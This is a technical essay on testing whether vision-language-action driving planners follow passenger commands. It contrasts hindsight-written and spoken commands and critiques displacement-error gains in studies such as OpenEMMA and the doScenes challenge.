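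The assumption that cues reveal 90 of 100 maneuvers is plausible. *Human Driver Behavior Prediction based on UrbanFlow* (2019) cites earlier work that predicted whether a driver would turn left, turn right or go straight on, up to 150 meters before the intersection, with a mean accuracy above 85 percent. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer tested a cruder method, a formula that extends the car's current speed and rate of turning and uses neither images nor words. When the recorded car turned by more than 30 degrees within three seconds, the formula gave the correct direction for 60 percent of left turns and 54 percent of right turns. In some of those cases the car may already have begun to turn, and a planner can use that cue too.

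Their results for Alpamayo 2 Super, a VLA with 34 billion parameters, resemble those of the planner that ignores commands. It predicted 90 percent of the recorded left turns and 88 percent of the right turns. On other drives, it was given commands for a legal maneuver that the driver had not made. It carried out 32 percent of these commands when the car was 15 meters from the stop line, but only 2 percent at the line. The recorded turns and the swapped commands come from different samples, so their percentages can't be compared precisely.

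### Scenes that leave the maneuver open

The argument has a limit, because the scene sometimes gives no hint of what the driver will do, and a matched command can then add information. Suppose the cues in the example's ten difficult approaches were absent instead of misleading, and the driver turned left in five of them and went straight on in the other five. A planner that ignores commands and predicts "straight on" whenever it finds no cue would then score 95.

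A third planner might follow the cues wherever they are clear and use the command only in the ten open approaches, again misreading one in ten. It would score 90 + 9 = 99 on matched commands. Without the commands it would have to guess in those ten approaches, and would score about 95. The researcher can fairly conclude that the commands improve the planner's predictions.

| Planner | Matched commands | Swapped commands |
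|---|---|---|
| Ignores the command | 95 | 5 |
| Follows the command everywhere, misreads one in ten | 90 | about 90 |
| Follows the command only where the scene is open | 99 | 9 |

The planner with the highest score on matched commands follows only 9 of the 100 swapped ones. The planner that always obeys has the lowest matched score, because it ignores the cues that would have revealed its misreadings. A gain from matched text is therefore evidence that a planner uses the words, but only from scenes where no cues conflicted with them. It doesn't show what the planner would do if a passenger asked to go straight after the car had moved into the left lane.

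Information theory puts a ceiling on that gain. *LangForce* (2026), a paper on VLA models, derives a bound that reads as follows in the symbols used above:

$$I(L'; A \mid S) \le H(L' \mid S)$$

*H*(*L′* | *S*) is the uncertainty about the command once the scene is known, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. *I* is the information the command adds about the path once the scene is known. It equals *H* minus the uncertainty about the command that remains once both the scene and the path are known.

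In the revised example, the command is certain in 90 approaches and has two equally likely values in the other ten, so the average uncertainty is 0.1 bits. If the hindsight commands name only the maneuver, anyone who has seen the drive knows the command, so the two sides are equal. The commands then add exactly 0.1 bits per approach, a tenth of what they would add if both values were equally likely in every approach.

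*APT* (2026) concludes that if the uncertainty about the command is at most ε, the best model that ignores commands has a training loss at most ε higher than the best model that reads them. The paper argues that training tends toward the model that ignores commands because it is simpler.

Experiments with robots show a similar pattern. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) tested VLA models with missing and incorrect prompts on tasks from two benchmarks. With these prompts, every model tested on both benchmarks succeeded at least twice as often when the scene clearly indicated the task as when the scene was ambiguous. The models differed greatly in how much they depended on the prompt. One version of SmolVLA failed all 500 attempts without a prompt and completed 11 of 12 with the correct one. It evidently needed the text, but this comparison doesn't show whether it would perform a different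 task if asked.

In the same experiments, information about the words in the prompt reached the models' later layers but hardly changed the robot's behavior. A simple classifier could identify the category of prompt from the models' internal activations with over 99 percent accuracy.

### The same intersection on another day

A log may contain several drives through the same intersection, some turning left and others going straight on. One objection to the second premise is therefore that a researcher could pair a left turn with a similar approach that carries the command "go straight on", and use each drive as the missing alternative to the other. Medical researchers make a similar comparison between patients of the same age and medical history who received different treatments.

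Such comparisons require overlap, also called positivity. *A First Course in Causal Inference*, a textbook, states the condition as

$$0 < e(X) < 1$$

where *X* is everything the researcher knows about a case beforehand and *e*(*X*) is the probability that such a case receives the treatment. Every type of case must have had some chance of either treatment. On the road, *X* corresponds to the context *S*, and the treatment to the label "turn left". Because the label follows the drive, *e*(*S*) is simply the probability that a driver in that context turned left.

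Shortly before the corner, the probability that a car will turn, given its position and speed, is usually close to 0 or 1. A car about to turn has typically moved into the left lane and slowed down, while a car going straight on is in the middle lane at full speed. Few cars go straight on from the turning car's position and speed, so the log usually contains none to compare it with.

The researcher could describe the approaches more loosely, for instance by map location alone. Both commands would then occur often, but the paired cars would differ in lane and speed, and a planner could use those differences to produce the right path for each without reading the command. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes the general point that recording more features of each case makes a comparison more likely to be fair, but also makes the treatment easier to predict, so overlap becomes less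 plausible.

*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) examines strict overlap, which keeps *e*(*X*) a fixed distance from both 0 and 1. Under this condition, the average values of the features can differ between the two groups only to a limited extent, and the limit tightens as the number of features grows. With very many features, the groups have to be almost balanced on average across all of them. A set of camera images contains millions of pixel values, many of which shift when the car changes lanes. Using a short summary of the scene instead would make the condition easier to meet, but the researcher would then have to show that the planner cannot pick up cues that the summary omits.

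The objection is stronger farther from the corner, before the driver has begun to prepare. If two contexts look identical to the planner but carry different commands, a planner that ignores the commands must give the same output for both and get one wrong, so success on both would show that it used the commands. These contexts are the open scenes described above, so the evidence has the same limit.

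The command may also make no difference to the score when the car is far from the turn. At 50 kilometers per hour, a car covers about 70 meters in five seconds. If the planner predicts five seconds ahead and the car is 100 meters from the corner, the recorded paths for two different commands both end before the intersection, and both may be straight. Once the car is close enough for the prediction to include the turn, the planner may be able to infer it from the car's lane and speed. You et al. keep the starting scene fixed and change only the command, rather than searching for similar scenes, because comparing commands across scenes changes the surroundings along with the language.

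### Commands with mistakes in them

Annotators sometimes get the maneuver wrong, for example by confusing left and right, so the command and the drive occasionally disagree. In doPlan, Roy, Tandon and colleagues identified 851 instructions that asked only for a single left or right turn. They found a turn in the requested direction in the driving log for 612 of them. The remaining 239, or 28 percent, may not all be annotator mistakes, because the researchers used software to detect turns and it may have missed some.

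When planners are scored against the recorded path, commands that mistakenly name the wrong direction penalize obedience. Suppose that five of 100 commands contain this mistake. A planner that obeys every command perfectly departs from the recording in those five cases and scores 95. A planner that ignores the commands and predicts the driver perfectly scores 100.

A researcher could use the mistaken commands as a test by finding them, discarding those that ask for a turn where there is no street, and scoring whether the planner follows the rest. This amounts to swapping commands deliberately, but with far fewer cases and no control over which maneuvers they cover.

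### Commands spoken in time

Commands given in advance also have a weakness, because they can match the drive without influencing it. Suppose a driver and a passenger travel to the same station on 20 mornings, and both know the way. Each time, the passenger says "turn left here" and the driver turns left. The command and the drive agree on all 20 trips, even though the driver would have turned left without being told.

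The destination leads to both the command and the turn, which statisticians call confounding. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer use *U* for common causes that the recording does not fully capture, such as the driver's destination or preferences. Because of *U*, the paths observed after a command, *P*(*A* | *L* = ℓ, *S*), can differ from the paths that would follow if someone set the command independently of the destination, *P*(*A* | do(*L* = ℓ), *S*).

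Martinez-Sanchez and Greer require several assumptions for the observed and interventional probabilities to be equal. The context *S* must account for the common causes of the command and the path. Each command must have had some chance of occurring in that context, which is the overlap condition again. The path observed after a command must be the one that would have followed if an experimenter had assigned that command (consistency). Finally, *S* must end before the command. If it includes images from after the passenger spoke, the car may already be braking because of what she said, and comparing cars that brake equally would hide part of the command's effect.

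Random assignment prevents the common causes from influencing the command. If a coin toss decides whether the passenger says "turn left here" or "go straight on", her destination cannot affect which one she says. Holland calls the difference between the average responses of the two observed groups the prima facie causal effect, and shows that it equals the true average effect when treatment is independent of everything else about the units. Ordinary passengers choose commands according to where they want to go, so their commands are not randomly assigned.

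This objection is right that giving a command early doesn't prove it influenced the driver, but the two kinds of command still differ. A prospective command may have had a large effect on the driver or none, and a suitable experiment could measure that effect. A hindsight command had no effect on the driver because it was written after the drive.

An ordinary command given before a maneuver can be just as uninformative for testing a planner as one written afterward, if it matches the drive. On the way to the station, the passenger asks for the left turn before it happens, but the car's lane and speed also reveal it, so a planner that does not use her command can score as well as one that does. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer also recorded random commands to a human driver. The scene before a random command cannot be used to predict it, but once the driver starts to brake or change lanes in response,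 the planner can again infer the maneuver from the car's motion.

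## What a planner can learn from hindsight commands

Hindsight commands are poor tests of obedience, but they can help train a planner. Robotics researchers label finished recordings with goals or instructions that the recordings happen to satisfy, and some robots trained on these labels carry out requests that people make in advance. The method depends on conditions that driving logs often don't meet.

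### Goals reached by accident

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. If it earns a reward only for complete success, it may never earn one and so learn nothing. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) compares this to a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The same movements would have scored if the net had been farther to the right, and the player can learn from that.

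Their method needs a model that receives a goal along with the current state. It has four steps:

1. The program picks a goal, and the model tries to reach it.
2. The program stores every step of the attempt with the original goal and the reward earned.
3. It stores the same steps again with a different goal, in the simplest version the state in which the attempt ended, and recalculates the reward. Measured against this goal, the attempt succeeded.
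4. The model trains on a random sample of both kinds of record.

An experiment with a row of bits illustrates this. Each action flips one bit, and the goal is a randomly chosen pattern. A standard learning algorithm solved rows of up to 13 bits, and with relabeling it solved rows of up to 50. A row of 50 bits has more than a quadrillion patterns, so the model could not have practiced each one and had to learn how goals relate to actions in general.

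Andrychowicz et al. justify the relabeling by noting that a goal influences what the program does but not how its surroundings respond. Flipping the third bit has the same result whichever pattern the program was aiming for. Likewise, steering left takes a car left whether or not a passenger asked for it.

### Instructions for finished robot movements

In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2020) applied this idea to sentences. People remotely operated a simulated robot arm at a table with a door, a drawer, buttons and a block, and did whatever the objects allowed. Software cut the recordings into windows of one to two seconds and used the last image of each window as that window's goal. For less than 1 percent of the data, annotators watched a window and wrote the instruction that would take the arm from the first frame to the last. This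 labeling closely resembles the taxi test that Roy and colleagues used for doScenes.

The model learned to imitate the recorded movements when given either the goal image or the sentence. It converted both into the same internal form, so although few windows had sentences, it could follow instructions using skills learned from the many without text. In tests with sentences and no goal images, it completed 68.6 percent of single instructions across 18 tasks and 52.1 percent of the work in 925 four-step sequences. A model trained on 100 conventional demonstrations of each task, also with hindsight instructions, scored 20.0 and 7.1 percent.

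The test instructions also began as hindsight commands, which annotators wrote while watching completed tasks, but the model received them before it moved. The same table allows many tasks, so the model would have struggled to do well on so many sequences without using the instructions. The experiment took place in one simulated room with a fixed set of objects.

*Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2022) uses 80,000 demonstrations by human operators of a real robot in an office kitchen. Before each demonstration, the operator received one of 551 fixed commands. The researchers wanted to add more specific language to these commands. For instance, a demonstration of picking up a can may also show how to pick up the leftmost of three cans.

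Annotators saw the first and last frames of 2,800 demonstrations and wrote two instructions for each. The researchers fine-tuned the image-and-text model CLIP on these. They then used it to compare 18,719 candidate instructions with each demonstration in the larger collection, and kept the instructions it rated at least 20 percent probable. This produced 38,516 relabeled demonstrations.

A model trained with the added labels succeeded in 60.0 percent of trials on 60 new instructions, compared with 42.5 percent for a model trained on only the original commands and the annotators' text. In one scene with three cans, it picked up the left, middle or right can as instructed. The comparison models repeated the same motion or chose a can at random. Because the scene stayed the same while the instruction changed, this example tests whether the model obeys, which matched commands cannot do.

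The useful labels were those that correctly distinguished one recorded movement from another. Extra wording alone did not help, and success fell to 27.5 percent when Xiao and colleagues swapped words for synonyms without consulting the images. Accuracy also mattered. Success fell to 35.0 percent when they kept CLIP's ten best instructions for every demonstration, which produced 800,000 labels, about 57 percent of them accurate.

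### From an old label to a new command

A planner can learn from a label even though the label had no effect on the recorded driver. During training, the planner receives a scene and a sentence, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to bring its output closer to the recorded path. If, in similar scenes, cars labeled "turn left" go left and cars labeled "go straight on" go straight, the planner can reduce its error by using the sentence. When the planner later drives, a passenger's words enter through the same input and can change the path.

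Martinez-Sanchez and Greer leave open whether a planner trained this way will follow a new command that conflicts with the cues in a recording. That depends partly on how often the planner had to use the commands during training.

### How much the words add

The previous section used conditional mutual information to measure what a command adds once the scene is known. It can also be written as a reduction in uncertainty about the path:

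$$I(L'; A \mid S) = H(A \mid S) - H(A \mid S, L')$$

*H*(*A* | *S*) is the uncertainty about the path for someone who knows only the scene. *H*(*A* | *S*, *L′*) is the uncertainty that remains once they have also read the hindsight command.

Suppose that ten approaches look identical to a planner. Nine drivers turned left and one went straight on, and all the commands are correct. A common training penalty is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the planner gave to what happened. A planner that ignores the commands minimizes its average penalty by giving a left turn a probability of 0.9. Its penalty is then 0.15 bits for each left turn and 3.32 bits for the straight drive, an average of 0.47 bits. A planner that reads the command can give the right maneuver a probability of 1, which reduces the penalty to zero, so the command adds an average of 0.47 bits of information.

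| Drivers who turned left in scenes that look identical | Average penalty without the command | What the command adds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the 90 percent case, the one driver who went straight on accounts for about 71 percent of the total penalty. Most of the training signal for using the command therefore comes from drives that a viewer would not have predicted, and ordinary driving data contains few of these close to a turn.

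Robotics papers from 2025 and 2026 use the same reasoning to explain why VLAs ignore language. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) derives that a model gains little from reading commands, as *APT* also describes, and attributes this to datasets whose instructions vary too little for a given image. *LangForce* makes the stronger claim that ordinary imitation cannot teach a model to depend on the instruction when the image determines it. It proposes a training objective that rewards actions for matching the parts of an instruction that the image does not reveal.

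If every recorded car at a certain kind of junction turned left, the recordings contain no example of going straight on there, and a new training objective does not supply one. The model may still be able to follow an instruction to go straight on, by applying what it learned in scenes that allowed more than one action. A new objective might also make better use of those scenes.

### Recent motion as a shortcut

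A planner can predict a turn from something that accompanies the turn but doesn't cause it. This is a form of causal confusion, which de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine studied in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). Martinez-Sanchez and Greer cite that paper on both the problem and the value of targeted interventions.

A planner could learn to predict a turn from the car's recent motion, because the driver's decision to turn causes both the slowing beforehand and the turn itself. If the car has begun to slow for a left turn and a passenger then asks it to go straight, a planner that has learned to continue the motion will still turn left.

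When Martinez-Sanchez and Greer gave a fine-tuned version of Alpamayo 2 Super swapped commands at the stop line, it made the correct maneuver only 3 percentage points more often than without a command. They then made the car appear parked by repeating the current image and setting its recent motion to stationary. The gain rose to 15 points, and the average difference in final heading between "left" and "right" commands grew from 7 to 40 degrees.

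The planner had evidently learned some connection between words and maneuvers that had little effect during a normal approach. The test does not isolate the influence of recent motion, because it also changed the images and produced input unlike the training data. For fine-tuned Qwen-Drive, another VLA, the gain fell instead, from 42 points to 33.

Both planners had been fine-tuned on drives with prospective prompts from Google Maps, so writing commands in advance does not prevent this problem. Removing the motion history would also be a poor solution, because a planner needs to know how fast the car is going. A training set could instead pair the same history with different commands and paths, so that the history alone would not predict the maneuver.

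### When the van lets you in

Some hindsight commands describe events the driver did not control. Suppose 100 drivers signal and edge toward a gap in front of a van. In 60 cases the van's driver makes room, and an annotator writes "go after the van lets you in". In the other 40 the gap closes, the merging driver brakes, and the annotator writes "wait behind the van".

All 100 labels are accurate. But every recording with the first label shows a van making room, so a planner trained on them gets no example of a van refusing under that command. It may learn that edging over is always followed by a gap, when the move fails four times in ten.

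Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that more data does not correct this kind of error. In their example, a dataset contains three actions in equal numbers. One always earns 1 point. The other two are gambles, and one of these sometimes earns 1 point but loses 2.5 on average. If a model learns to imitate all the attempts that earned 1 point, a third of its examples come from that gamble and two-thirds from the safe action. It chooses in the same proportions and earns

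$$\tfrac{1}{3}(-2.5) + \tfrac{2}{3}(1) \approx -0.17$$

The safe action would have earned 1 point every time. Attempts in which the gamble lost have a different label, so the model does not learn from them when the target is 1 point.

Paster and colleagues also prove when such imitation is reliable, assuming unlimited data and a model that learns it perfectly. The model reaches a goal consistently if and only if the surroundings respond to each action with the same probabilities in attempts that reached the goal as in all attempts. The van example fails this condition because the van makes room in 60 percent of all attempts but in 100 percent of those labeled "go after the van lets you in".

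A label such as "try to merge in front of the van" would cover all 100 attempts and leave the probability at 60 percent. The planner could then learn what to do when the gap opens and when it closes. Paster and colleagues' remedy is similar. Their program groups attempts so that an attempt's group gives no information about chance events, then labels each attempt with its group's average result. In the gambling example, this method earned the maximum of 1 point, while imitation based on individual results earned about −0.02.

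Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) apply the argument to driving in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*. The same turn can take a car safely through an intersection or into a crash, depending on what other drivers intend. In their numerical example, one action earns 10 or −10 and another earns 6 or 4, with equal odds in each case. A model asked for a result of 10 will choose the first action, although its average is 0 and the other's is 5. They call this optimism bias. Their planner predicts the car's options separately from how traffic responds, then looks for a plan that does well even in the worst predicted case.

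These experiments used numerical targets, so applying their results to driving commands in words is an inference. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows more generally that imitating relabeled outcomes does not necessarily improve on the behavior in the data. It also offers a modification that guarantees improvement under some assumptions. The underlying practice remains common, and *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) lists uses in robotics and in training language models to reason.

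The risk is greater for commands that depend on other drivers, such as merging or turning across oncoming traffic, than for "turn left here" at an empty junction. A planner that updates its path several times a second may also detect that a van is not making room. Driving logs also lack the driver's original goal, which hindsight experience replay stores alongside the new one. An annotator who sees a car stay behind a van may not realize that the car's driver tried to merge, in which case the command will omit the failed attempt.

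### Adding an alternative to the same scene

Researchers can invent the missing alternatives. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for small robots that move through buildings and outdoor spaces. The training recordings had no text. Software split each recording at the points where the robot changed direction and gave every piece one of six simple labels, such as "turn left" or "go forward". A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote hindsight instructions for each recording and removed those that contradicted the motion.

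At each dividing point, the same model proposed another action the robot could have taken and a simple command to start it. For a robot that had gone straight down a walkway, it might propose "turn right at the orange table" and the simple command "turn right". A smaller model then generated eight steps of motion from the recorded image, so the training set could contain one image with several instructions, each leading to a different motion.

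The smaller model had itself learned from hindsight commands, because its six labels came from the recorded motion. Glossop and colleagues found that it followed the labels well, which they attribute to how closely each label matches the motion at that moment, whatever the image shows.

They also use information theory to explain why their method should work. If the recorded left turn and an invented right turn appear equally often with one image, the command adds 1 bit of information, whereas before the invented turn was added it might have added almost nothing. They aim to pair each image with a wider variety of simple commands while keeping each full instruction tied to just one simple command. They acknowledge that the calculation applies only approximately to their data.

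The final dataset had 65,000 hindsight labels and 86,000 invented motions. Eleven people judged a sample of 440 labels and found about 60 percent of the hindsight labels and 70 percent of those for invented motions fully correct. Hindsight labels often misdescribed how the robot moved relative to nearby objects, and some invented motions would probably have led to a collision.

Glossop and colleagues compared two versions of the same VLA, one trained only on hindsight labels and the other trained on the alternatives as well. They tested each version on 27 instructions, with five trials per instruction. They report a 27 percent improvement, but their results for individual instructions add up to 68 successes in 135 trials with the alternatives and 23 without, a difference of 33 percentage points. They describe the version trained without the alternatives as largely ignoring language and falling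 back on generic movements.

One pair of instructions is an exception. When told to move to the left or right of a pillar, the hindsight-only version succeeded in all ten trials, while the version with alternatives succeeded in two. The version with alternatives did better on the other left-and-right pairs, but success was usually more frequent on one side than on the other.

A second experiment, with a robot arm, gives clearer evidence about when commands matter. With only the relevant objects on the table, the two versions did about equally well, with 35 and 32 successes in 60 trials. When the researchers added other objects, so that several tasks were possible, the version with alternatives succeeded 32 times and the hindsight-only version 19 times. (The paper prints 35 as the total for the version with alternatives, but its rows add up to 32.) The hindsight-only version put a mushroom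 on a plate in eight of ten trials but never put it in a pot or on a cloth when asked.

These gains may not carry over fully to road traffic. The invented motions have no images of what the robot would have seen along the way. When a person walked in front of the navigation robot, its success rate in the morning trials fell from 63 to 37 percent, partly because it often failed to resume the task. Glossop and colleagues suggest that slow processing or the missing images may be why. A car's alternative paths would also have to be safe around other vehicles, and the log doesn't show how those vehicles would have reacted. SimLingo, a driving model trained in simulation, also uses several alternative paths for one scene.

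### The same videos with different commands

None of these experiments compares hindsight and prospective commands for the same drives. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer have planned such a comparison, but it was still pending in November 2026. They would fine-tune identical copies of a planner on the same videos, with the same number of examples and computing budget, and vary only the source and timing of the language.

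One copy would receive the navigation app's prompts, others would receive hindsight text from each of the four annotators, and another would receive no commands. The copy without commands would show how much improvement comes from fine-tuning on the camera, roads and driving style rather than from the commands. All copies would then be tested on new passenger instructions and requests for maneuvers that the recorded driver did not make.

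Differences in wording could confound the result. Google Maps usually names the road, which the recorded passenger almost never did. Annotators may write more like a passenger, so a planner trained on hindsight text could perform better simply because that text resembles the test language. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer intend to measure this similarity. They also propose trying different starting times for the same hindsight text, which would separate the effect of timing from that of wording.

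When a command is given could matter even though every copy of the planner trains on the same paths, because the images paired with an early command reveal less about the turn. Changing who writes the command still leaves each scene with only the maneuver the driver made, so forward-looking wording alone may do little for a planner that has learned to rely on the car's motion.

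## What a lower error against the recorded path shows

To find out whether a planner uses language, researchers often run it twice on the same recording, once with the matched command and once without, and compare the average displacement error (ADE). A lower error with the command doesn't show that the planner follows instructions, because researchers score both runs against the same recorded path and neither run includes a command for a different maneuver.

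The doScenes Instructed Driving Challenge, a 2026 competition run by Mi3 Lab at the University of California, Merced, scores this difference. A planner may use camera images, a map, the car's path over the past two seconds and a doScenes instruction, and it predicts the next six seconds. The organizers define the gain from the instruction as

$$\Delta\mathrm{ADE} = \mathrm{ADE}_{\text{baseline}} - \mathrm{ADE}_{\text{instruction}}$$

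where the baseline receives no instruction. A positive value means that the path predicted with the instruction was closer to the driver's.

Mi3 Lab calls the text "privileged information", which a model limited to past motion and the scene would not have. The program of the workshop that hosted the challenge, Mi3 Lab's *Vision, Language, and Multimodal Human Instructions for Interactive Intelligent Vehicles* (2026), describes instructions for maneuvers that are "upcoming" for the planner, though the annotators had already watched them when they wrote the instructions.

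### A hint about the answer

In the worked example that introduced ADE, a slightly wide left turn had an error of 1 meter against the recorded left turn, and a path straight ahead had an error of 5 meters. Suppose the scene gives no clue about what the driver will do, and a planner without a command picks one of these two paths at random. Its average error is 3 meters. Given "turn left here", it picks the left turn, and its error drops by 2 meters, to 1 meter.

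Now suppose the car is already braking in the left-turn lane. The planner predicts the left turn with or without the command, so the command does not reduce its error. The planner is as able to follow commands as before, but this time the command adds no information about the recorded path.

A positive gain is evidence that the planner is sensitive to the text if it exceeds the planner's normal variation between runs. It also shows that the text helped predict the recorded path, but other hints could do the same. Telling the planner that the car ended up 8 meters to the left would also lower its error, although no passenger would give directions that way. Mi3 Lab expects the largest gains in ambiguous scenes, complex maneuvers and unusual situations, where a hint can help most.

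*NudgeVAD* (2026) tested what happens when a planner already has the hint from another source. Its system uses text to adjust the path proposed by VAD, an existing planner that receives a maneuver command from a fixed set. When this command was reliable, the text added almost nothing over a version of VAD fine-tuned without language for the same amount of computing.

When the category was random, the text lowered the error much more. The system's ADE over six seconds was 2.806 meters with the text and 3.166 without it. The planner evidently used the sentence to recover information that the category no longer supplied. But the sentence still described the recorded drive, so this experiment doesn't show whether a different sentence would have produced a different maneuver.

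The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Removing the text from *NudgeVAD*'s system raised the error by 0.360 meters, but with the text, the system's error was only 0.312 meters lower than that of the version of VAD trained without language. A planner trained with text may do worse without it partly because it is unfamiliar with missing text. The two baselines differ by only about 5 centimeters, but some gains reported for other planners are no larger than that.

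### OpenEMMA on 849 scenes

Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues used OpenEMMA for the comparison, with LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, to interpret the images and text. From 3,924 doScenes annotations, they selected the 1,423 that contained an instruction the car could act on. They ran OpenEMMA on 849 scenes, first without an instruction and then with each instruction written for the scene. For scenes with several instructions, they calculated the lowest, average and highest ADE.

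| Mean ADE in meters | No instruction | Best instruction per scene | Average over instructions | Worst instruction per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 6,201.443 | 9.999 | 78.527 | 151.420 |
| Worst 2.5% removed | 2.879 | 2.732 | 2.929 | 3.11 |

Over all scenes, instructions reduced OpenEMMA's mean error from 6,201 to 78.5 meters, or by 98.7 percent. Almost all of this reduction comes from a few scenes in which OpenEMMA, without instructions, predicted points far outside the recorded surroundings. Removing the worst 2.5 percent of scenes, about 21, lowers the mean error without instructions to 2.879 meters, so those scenes must have had an average error of about 250 kilometers.

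These failures often occurred when the car had to stand still for a long time, such as at a red light. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues think the instructions helped OpenEMMA understand that it should wait. They may be right, and avoiding such failures would be useful in itself, but any extra sentence in the prompt might have made the failures less common. Running the same scenes with an irrelevant sentence or a swapped command would help separate these explanations.

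With the worst scenes removed, the average instruction raised the average displacement error (ADE) by 1.7 percent, from 2.879 to 2.929 meters. The paper's abstract reports that "well-phrased prompts" improved ADE by up to 5.1 percent. That figure comes from choosing the instruction with the lowest ADE for each scene, which reduces the mean to 2.732 meters.

This selection uses hindsight a second time. The annotators had already seen the drive when they wrote the instructions, and the researchers then used the recorded path to choose among them. A passenger can't choose her words this way, because the path doesn't exist yet when she speaks.

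Choosing the best result can also produce a gain when the words have no effect. Suppose a planner ignores instructions, but its output varies at random, so that each run has an equal chance of an ADE of 2.5 or 3.3 meters. Its average is 2.9 meters. If two annotators wrote instructions for the scene, the planner runs twice with text. The better run has an error of 2.5 meters three times in four and 3.3 meters otherwise:

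$$\tfrac{3}{4}(2.5) + \tfrac{1}{4}(3.3) = 2.7$$

The better instruction would appear to reduce the error by 0.2 meters, even though neither instruction had any effect. The worse of the two runs would average 3.1 meters. These invented figures are close to the reported 2.732, 2.929 and 3.11 meters, so the spread between the best and worst instructions could come from wording, chance or both.

Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that the model's output can vary at random, but argue that a consistent shift over many scenes would still indicate an effect of the instruction. This argument works for the average over instructions, where random variation tends to cancel out, but not for the best instruction per scene, because selecting the best result always favors runs that did well by chance. It would be fairer to run OpenEMMA without an instruction the same number of times and select its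 best result as well.

### Longer instructions and moving objects

Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues also looked at what makes a good instruction. Instructions of up to four words increased the error from 3.001 to 3.323 meters. Those of nine to twelve words reduced it from 2.916 to 2.887 meters, the largest improvement for any length, but only 3 centimeters. Instructions of 19 words or more had the lowest error, 2.784 meters, but OpenEMMA's error without instructions was also lowest on those scenes, at 2.795 meters.

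The results by type of reference show the same difficulty.

| What the instruction mentions | ADE without instruction | ADE with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No object in the scene | 3.014 m | 3.397 m |
| Fixed objects only | 3.054 m | 3.027 m |
| Moving objects only | 2.830 m | 2.764 m |
| Fixed and moving objects | 2.829 m | 2.783 m |

The paper concludes that OpenEMMA benefits from references to moving objects, such as "Follow the yellow car". But the scenes with such references already had lower errors without any text, and the instructions reduced those errors by at most 7 centimeters. Roy and colleagues had also ruled out open-loop scoring for such instructions.

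The largest change in the table is a 38-centimeter increase for instructions that mention no object. This group includes simple requests such as "Go straight", which should be among the easiest to check. ADE doesn't show whether OpenEMMA misinterpreted them or went the right way at the wrong speed.

Two scenes illustrate what the text can change. In one, OpenEMMA planned a left turn into oncoming traffic when it had no instruction, but planned to go straight when given "Go straight when the stoplight turns green." In the other, an instruction to stop at the curb before a crosswalk kept the planned path away from pedestrians. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues chose these scenes as examples of instructions that helped. Repeated runs would show whether the change was consistent, and requesting a different safe maneuver would show whether OpenEMMA could follow instructions other than the matched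 one.

Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that "ADE alone cannot confirm that the model truly understood or executed the instruction", since a lower value only means the path is closer to one of several reasonable choices. They also warn that real passengers may word requests differently, which could reduce compliance. The setup treats every instruction as one to act on, which can make the model look more capable than it is when a request is unsafe or impossible. They call their results a demonstration of feasibility and recommend closed-loop tests.

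### The final challenge ranking

Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A DVDrive Approach for doScenes Instructed Driving Challenge*, report the final ranking for the track that allowed all inputs, where their team, MIC Lab, came first on a hidden test set. The final error in the table is the distance from the recorded path at six seconds.

| Entry | ADE | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without instruction | 7.11 m | 13.86 m |
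| Baseline with instruction | 7.20 m | 13.92 m |
| MIC Lab | 2.09 m | 5.59 m |
| NudgeVAD | 2.68 m | 5.57 m |
| UCF UrbanITY Lab | 2.76 m | 6.38 m |
| why | 3.33 m | 8.11 m |

The baseline again did slightly worse with the instruction. Its errors are much higher than the 2.879 and 2.929 meters that Mi3 Lab originally listed, perhaps because the final test used different scenes or a longer prediction.

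MIC Lab's error is 5.02 meters lower than the baseline's without an instruction. Under the challenge's formula, the entire difference would count as a gain from language. But MIC Lab also used a different planner, OmniDrive, gave it several camera views, and trained it on doScenes to predict six seconds ahead. Fu and colleagues do not report a run of their model without the instruction, so the result doesn't show how much the instruction contributed.

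In a smaller comparison on the validation set, the paper's changes to how OmniDrive processes camera views reduced the error from 0.372 to 0.358 meters, averaged over predictions of one, two and three seconds. The paper credits training with instructions for part of this improvement, but both versions received instructions, so the comparison can't isolate their effect.

In a separate ablation track, teams were asked to report results with and without language. This avoids comparing two unrelated planners, but the text still matches the recorded drive, so a gain in that track would mean the same as in the left-turn example.

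### Commands spoken before the maneuver

Martinez-Sanchez and Greer applied the same test to prospective commands. They took 5,012 moments from their passenger drives when a spoken direction was active, and had four VLAs predict the next three seconds with and without the direction. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning it on separate drives guided by Google Maps.

The table gives the ADE with the command minus the ADE without it, so a negative number is an improvement. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals.

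| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | +0.024 m (0.001 to 0.052) | +0.003 m (−0.010 to 0.018) |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | −0.010 m (−0.026 to 0.008) | +0.007 m (−0.010 to 0.029) |
| Qwen-Drive | −0.046 m (−0.062 to −0.031) | −0.052 m (−0.082 to −0.026) |
| Impromptu VLA | +0.008 m (0.001 to 0.018) | −0.025 m (−0.032 to −0.017) |

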